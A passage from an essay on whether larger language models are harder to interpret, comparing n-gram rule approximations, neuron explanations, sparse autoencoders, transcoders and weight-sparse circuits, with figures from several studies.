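The curves for the smallest and largest models cross at about 5.2 tokens and a distance of 0.44. The largest model needs more context than the smallest to reach distances above 0.44, and less to reach distances below it. The models can't be compared at a distance of 0.35, because none of the three gets that close to the rules with seven tokens.

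The largest model's advantage of a third of a token at a distance of 0.40 is less impressive than it sounds, because it comes from differences in distance of less than 0.01, measured on only ten Wikipedia sequences. Where a curve is nearly flat, a tiny difference in distance corresponds to a large difference in context. For the smallest model, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to 0.2 tokens of context between three and four tokens, but almost half a token between six and seven.

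Under L-infinity distance, the curves don't cross. The smallest model needs 4.3 tokens to reach a distance of 0.20, and the largest needs 5.1. To reach 0.15, the smallest needs 6.2 and the largest 7.0.

A fixed target also makes the larger model look easier to approximate, because its predictions are sharper. An alternative is to measure how much context the n-gram rules need to beat one-hot rules. By the earlier estimate, the best one-hot rules are about 0.50 away from the smallest Wikipedia model and 0.45 from the largest. Nguyen's rules get closer than that with about 3.5 tokens of context for the smallest model and about 4.9 for the largest. If both models are calibrated, as the estimate assumes, the larger one is harder to approximate by well over a token of context, a much bigger difference than any in the table.

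### Explanations of what happens inside

For methods that analyze a network's internals, complexity is usually the number of features or connections used, and fidelity is how well these reproduce the network's internal values or output.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of what each neuron in GPT-2 responds to. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on each token of a text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activity. Only just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI reported when announcing the work that the technique "works poorly for larger models", possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

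Since every description was short, this comparison holds complexity roughly fixed. But the score also depends on the person or model that writes the description. Average scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and people still wrote better ones than GPT-4. A low score for a neuron in a large model could therefore mean that GPT-4 missed a good description.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Many of the features correspond to a recognisable topic or pattern, but nobody has to describe them before the autoencoder's fit can be measured. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a series of models with the same architecture as GPT-4, up to GPT-4 itself. They measured the squared error of the reconstruction,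 on a scale where always guessing the average hidden state scores 1. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed a longer list of features to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the list grew.

The formula that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results shows how slow this can be. For 32 active features and a list of n features, it reduces to

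error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 n^(−0.163).

With 16 million features, the error is about 0.30. About 0.10 of that depends on the number of features, and halving this part would take about 70 times as many features, or more than a billion. The other 0.20 would remain with any number of features, and allowing 128 active features lowers it only to about 0.18. These figures extrapolate a fitted curve, but they suggest that this kind of explanation can't reach some error targets, however long it is.

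In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built replacement models for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable commercial model. In each, they replaced the network's feed-forward blocks with a transcoder, which predicts the output of those blocks from a small number of active features.

| Largest transcoder | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
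|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The transcoder for Haiku has more features and uses more of them at a time, but still leaves nearly twice the error. However, two models are too few to show a trend, and these differ in training as well as size. The comparison also leaves out attention, which the replacement model copies unchanged from the original. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the method shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to the prediction "Sally", but not how attention selected it. Transformers use attention to bring in distant text, so the error in the table leaves out part of how larger models differ from short rules.

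Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report the one result in the other direction, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss on that task at or below 0.15. They measured complexity by the number of connections left, averaged across tasks. The remaining circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on Python code. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same lowered its loss and shrank its circuits.

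This doesn't show that ordinary models become easier to interpret as they grow. The wider sparse network spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer, whereas an ordinary network gains working connections along with its neurons. The researchers also found it difficult to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They spent about a day understanding each of three small circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple.

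Small size doesn't make an ordinary, dense network easy to interpret either. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds explanations for a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, a far larger share than in dense models such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia. It compares sparse networks with dense ones, not small with large, so it doesn't show how interpretability changes with size.

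The autoencoder and weight-sparse results differ on the effect of size partly because an autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole hidden state, including everything a larger model tracks that a smaller one doesn't, while the weight-sparse study uses the same 20 tasks for every model. A larger network could well have a simpler way of closing a quotation and still take longer to explain as a whole, because it does many more things.

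### More behaviour outside short rules

People can check only so many rules, so the low-complexity part of the curve matters most in practice. In that part, the rules approximate larger models less well, both in Nguyen's comparisons and in the Pythia family. The crossing at 5.2 tokens doesn't help an auditor much, because even the five-token ruleset has 89 rules.

The studies of network internals strengthen this position because their features come from the network itself, so the extra features needed for the larger GPT-4-family models can't be explained as a side effect of choosing n-grams. If these trends continue, an explanation short enough to read will cover a smaller share of what a model does as models grow, and it will probably miss the abilities that made the larger model worth building.

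The best reply is that a prediction can have a short explanation even when no short n-gram rule approximates it well. For example, the quotation mark that closes a string in Python must match the one that opened it, whether single or double. If the string is longer than seven tokens, the opening mark is outside the context that Nguyen's rules use. As with the dragon's name, any single rule then differs from a model that always closes strings correctly by about 0.5, averaged over the two marks.

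Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found a circuit with only 12 nodes and 9 connections that closes a string with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. A worse model that always predicted the more common mark could match an n-gram table better, but it would hardly be easier to understand. A model's distance from n-gram rules therefore measures how poorly those rules explain it, and the distance can be large even when the model uses a simple algorithm.

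This reply works less well against the autoencoder results, which don't involve n-grams. Those results show that a larger model has more to explain in total, but not that any particular behaviour is more obscure. An investigator can ignore most of the network when studying how a model performs one task, but has to examine all of it to rule out that the model does something harmful anywhere. For that second purpose, larger models do look harder to interpret.

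### Nearly constant fidelity

A ninefold increase in parameters changed the variational distance between the model's predictions and those of Nguyen's seven-token rules by less than 0.01. If difficulty grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the same 610 rules should have approximated the largest model far less well. The differences in the table of target distances are also small, at most about a third of a token in either direction. On this view, interpreting a model means explaining its behaviour on text, and much of that behaviour stays simple because much of the text is easy to predict from the last few words.

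Work on other kinds of explanation gives some support. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* found that transcoders were at least as good as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. These models cover about the same range of sizes as Nguyen's, but the study compares two methods and doesn't establish a trend with size. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested size more directly, in image-recognition networks. It measured how well people could use explanations of single units, and scores were about 80% for all the networks, with little or no effect of size.

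However, a stable average can hide large failures at a few important positions. Suppose that 1% of positions matter most, such as those where a model begins to refuse or answer a dangerous request. The following numbers are invented.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the important 1% | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Distance at the other 99% | 0.390 | 0.386 |
| Average distance | 0.391 | 0.391 |

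An improvement of 0.004 at the ordinary positions is enough to cancel a rise of 0.4 at the important ones. Nguyen's averages can't rule out something like this, since the change of 0.009 on Wikipedia is more than twice the improvement in the example.

Studies of network internals suggest that the problem is real. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same top token as the original. To exclude easy cases, they kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement agreed with the original on 50% of these tokens. This figure isn't comparable with Nguyen's 78%, which includes every easy token in a children's story.

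Ameisen and colleagues also tried their method on a case where Haiku refused a disguised request for password-stealing software, written with jumbled letters and capitals. Almost everything in the diagram for the jumbled words was reconstruction error, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. An auditor would want to understand unusual requests like this one, but they barely affect an average over ordinary text.

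Some summary scores make an explanation look much better than it is. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues replaced GPT-4's hidden state with the reconstruction from their largest autoencoder. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the model's performance by a common measure, which compares the resulting loss with the loss after setting the hidden state to zero. But the resulting loss was no better than that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Zeroing the hidden state raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

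The vision study has a similar weakness. Its scores of about 80% fell sharply when the researchers made the task harder, so a test that shows no effect of size may be too easy to reveal one. For language models, a more informative comparison would report separate results for important positions chosen in advance. It could also report the share of positions where even the best rule is more than, say, 0.8 away from the model. If both measures stayed constant across model sizes, that would be much stronger evidence that size hardly matters than a constant average is.

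### Rules over concepts

Nguyen thinks current models clearly go well beyond n-gram rules. His example is writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, which takes more than associations between particular words. He speculates that a large model might still apply rules, but not to individual tokens, only to categories of words that occur in similar contexts. He didn't test this, and he leaves open whether anyone can write down such rules.

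With Nguyen's vocabulary of 32,678 tokens, there are about 3.5 × 10^13 possible three-token contexts. Sorting the tokens into 1,000 categories would reduce this to 10^9 three-category contexts, about 35,000 times fewer. The training text would then contain far more examples of each, so rules could look further back before contexts became too rare to count. For example, a rule could use counts for "the" followed by any adjective and any animal, even if "the tired ferret" is too rare to count.

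Using rules about categories instead of tokens might improve the approximation more for larger models than for smaller ones. A rule about animals fits a model only if the model treats animals alike, and a small model that has learned little about ferrets may not treat them like other animals. If larger models use categories more consistently, the same category rule will match them at more positions. *Circuit Tracing* reports that Haiku's features often represent richer abstractions than those of the 18-layer model, which hints that this may be true. If this argument is right, larger models look harder to interpret only because investigators have described them in terms of tokens.

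Rules of roughly this kind exist inside a small model. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, searched every attention head in GPT-2 small for pairs of features that together activate another feature. In one of their illustrations, a Canadian city followed at any distance by "speaks" makes "English" more likely. A single rule like this replaces separate rules for each city, and the gap between its two parts can be longer than any of Nguyen's patterns. About 100 rules were enough to describe most of the features well.

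A hundred rules is a long description of one feature, though, and the rules have exceptions. If the city is Montreal, for instance, "English" should become less likely. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had such exceptions. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fit them less well. Friedman and colleagues studied only one model, so their results can't show whether such rules fit larger models better.

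The test was also easier than detecting features in ordinary text. For each feature, it used the 100 passages that activated the feature most strongly and 100 that didn't activate it at all. Suppose a rule detects 90% of the active cases and wrongly fires on 10% of the inactive ones. With equal numbers of each, 90% of its detections would be correct, but fewer than 1% would be correct in ordinary text if the feature is active on only one token in 1,000.

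Defining the concepts is a harder problem for the whole approach, because the definitions may themselves be complex. A fixed list that assigns each of 32,678 tokens to one of 1,000 categories takes only about 10 bits per token, or 41 kilobytes in all. But the right category often depends on context. "Bank" may belong with rivers or with money, and a network may be needed to tell which. The rules would then be short only because the definitions contained the complexity, so a fair curve of fidelity against complexity would have to count both the rules and the definitions.

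Automatic methods don't reliably find the concepts a person would choose. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Their features also became less general as the transcoder grew, so adding features to improve fidelity can make individual concepts narrower.

Even a concept rule that matches every prediction in a test may not describe how the model makes them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues studied how a network chooses between one closing bracket and two at the end of a Python list. On short lists, its choices fit the obvious rule of using two brackets if the list is inside another list. But the circuit they found averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal weakens as the text gets longer. The researchers therefore expected the network to fail on long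 nested lists, which the obvious rule alone would have given them no reason to expect. The network did fail, closing these lists with one bracket instead of two, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

This objection applies to any curve that measures fidelity by outputs, including Nguyen's. A replacement model can match outputs better while representing the mechanism less accurately. In *Circuit Tracing*, transcoders with more features reproduced the original model's top token more often. But when Ameisen and colleagues altered some features and compared the effects in the original and replacement models, the larger transcoders were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects several layers later and considerably worse at predicting their size.

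One could test Nguyen's suggestion by fixing a set of word categories, adding category rules to his ruleset and repeating the comparison at several model sizes. If larger models follow such rules more closely, the added rules should reduce the distance more for them than for small ones. To check that the match isn't a coincidence, the test should include texts, such as long nested lists, for which the category rule and a plausible alternative make different predictions.
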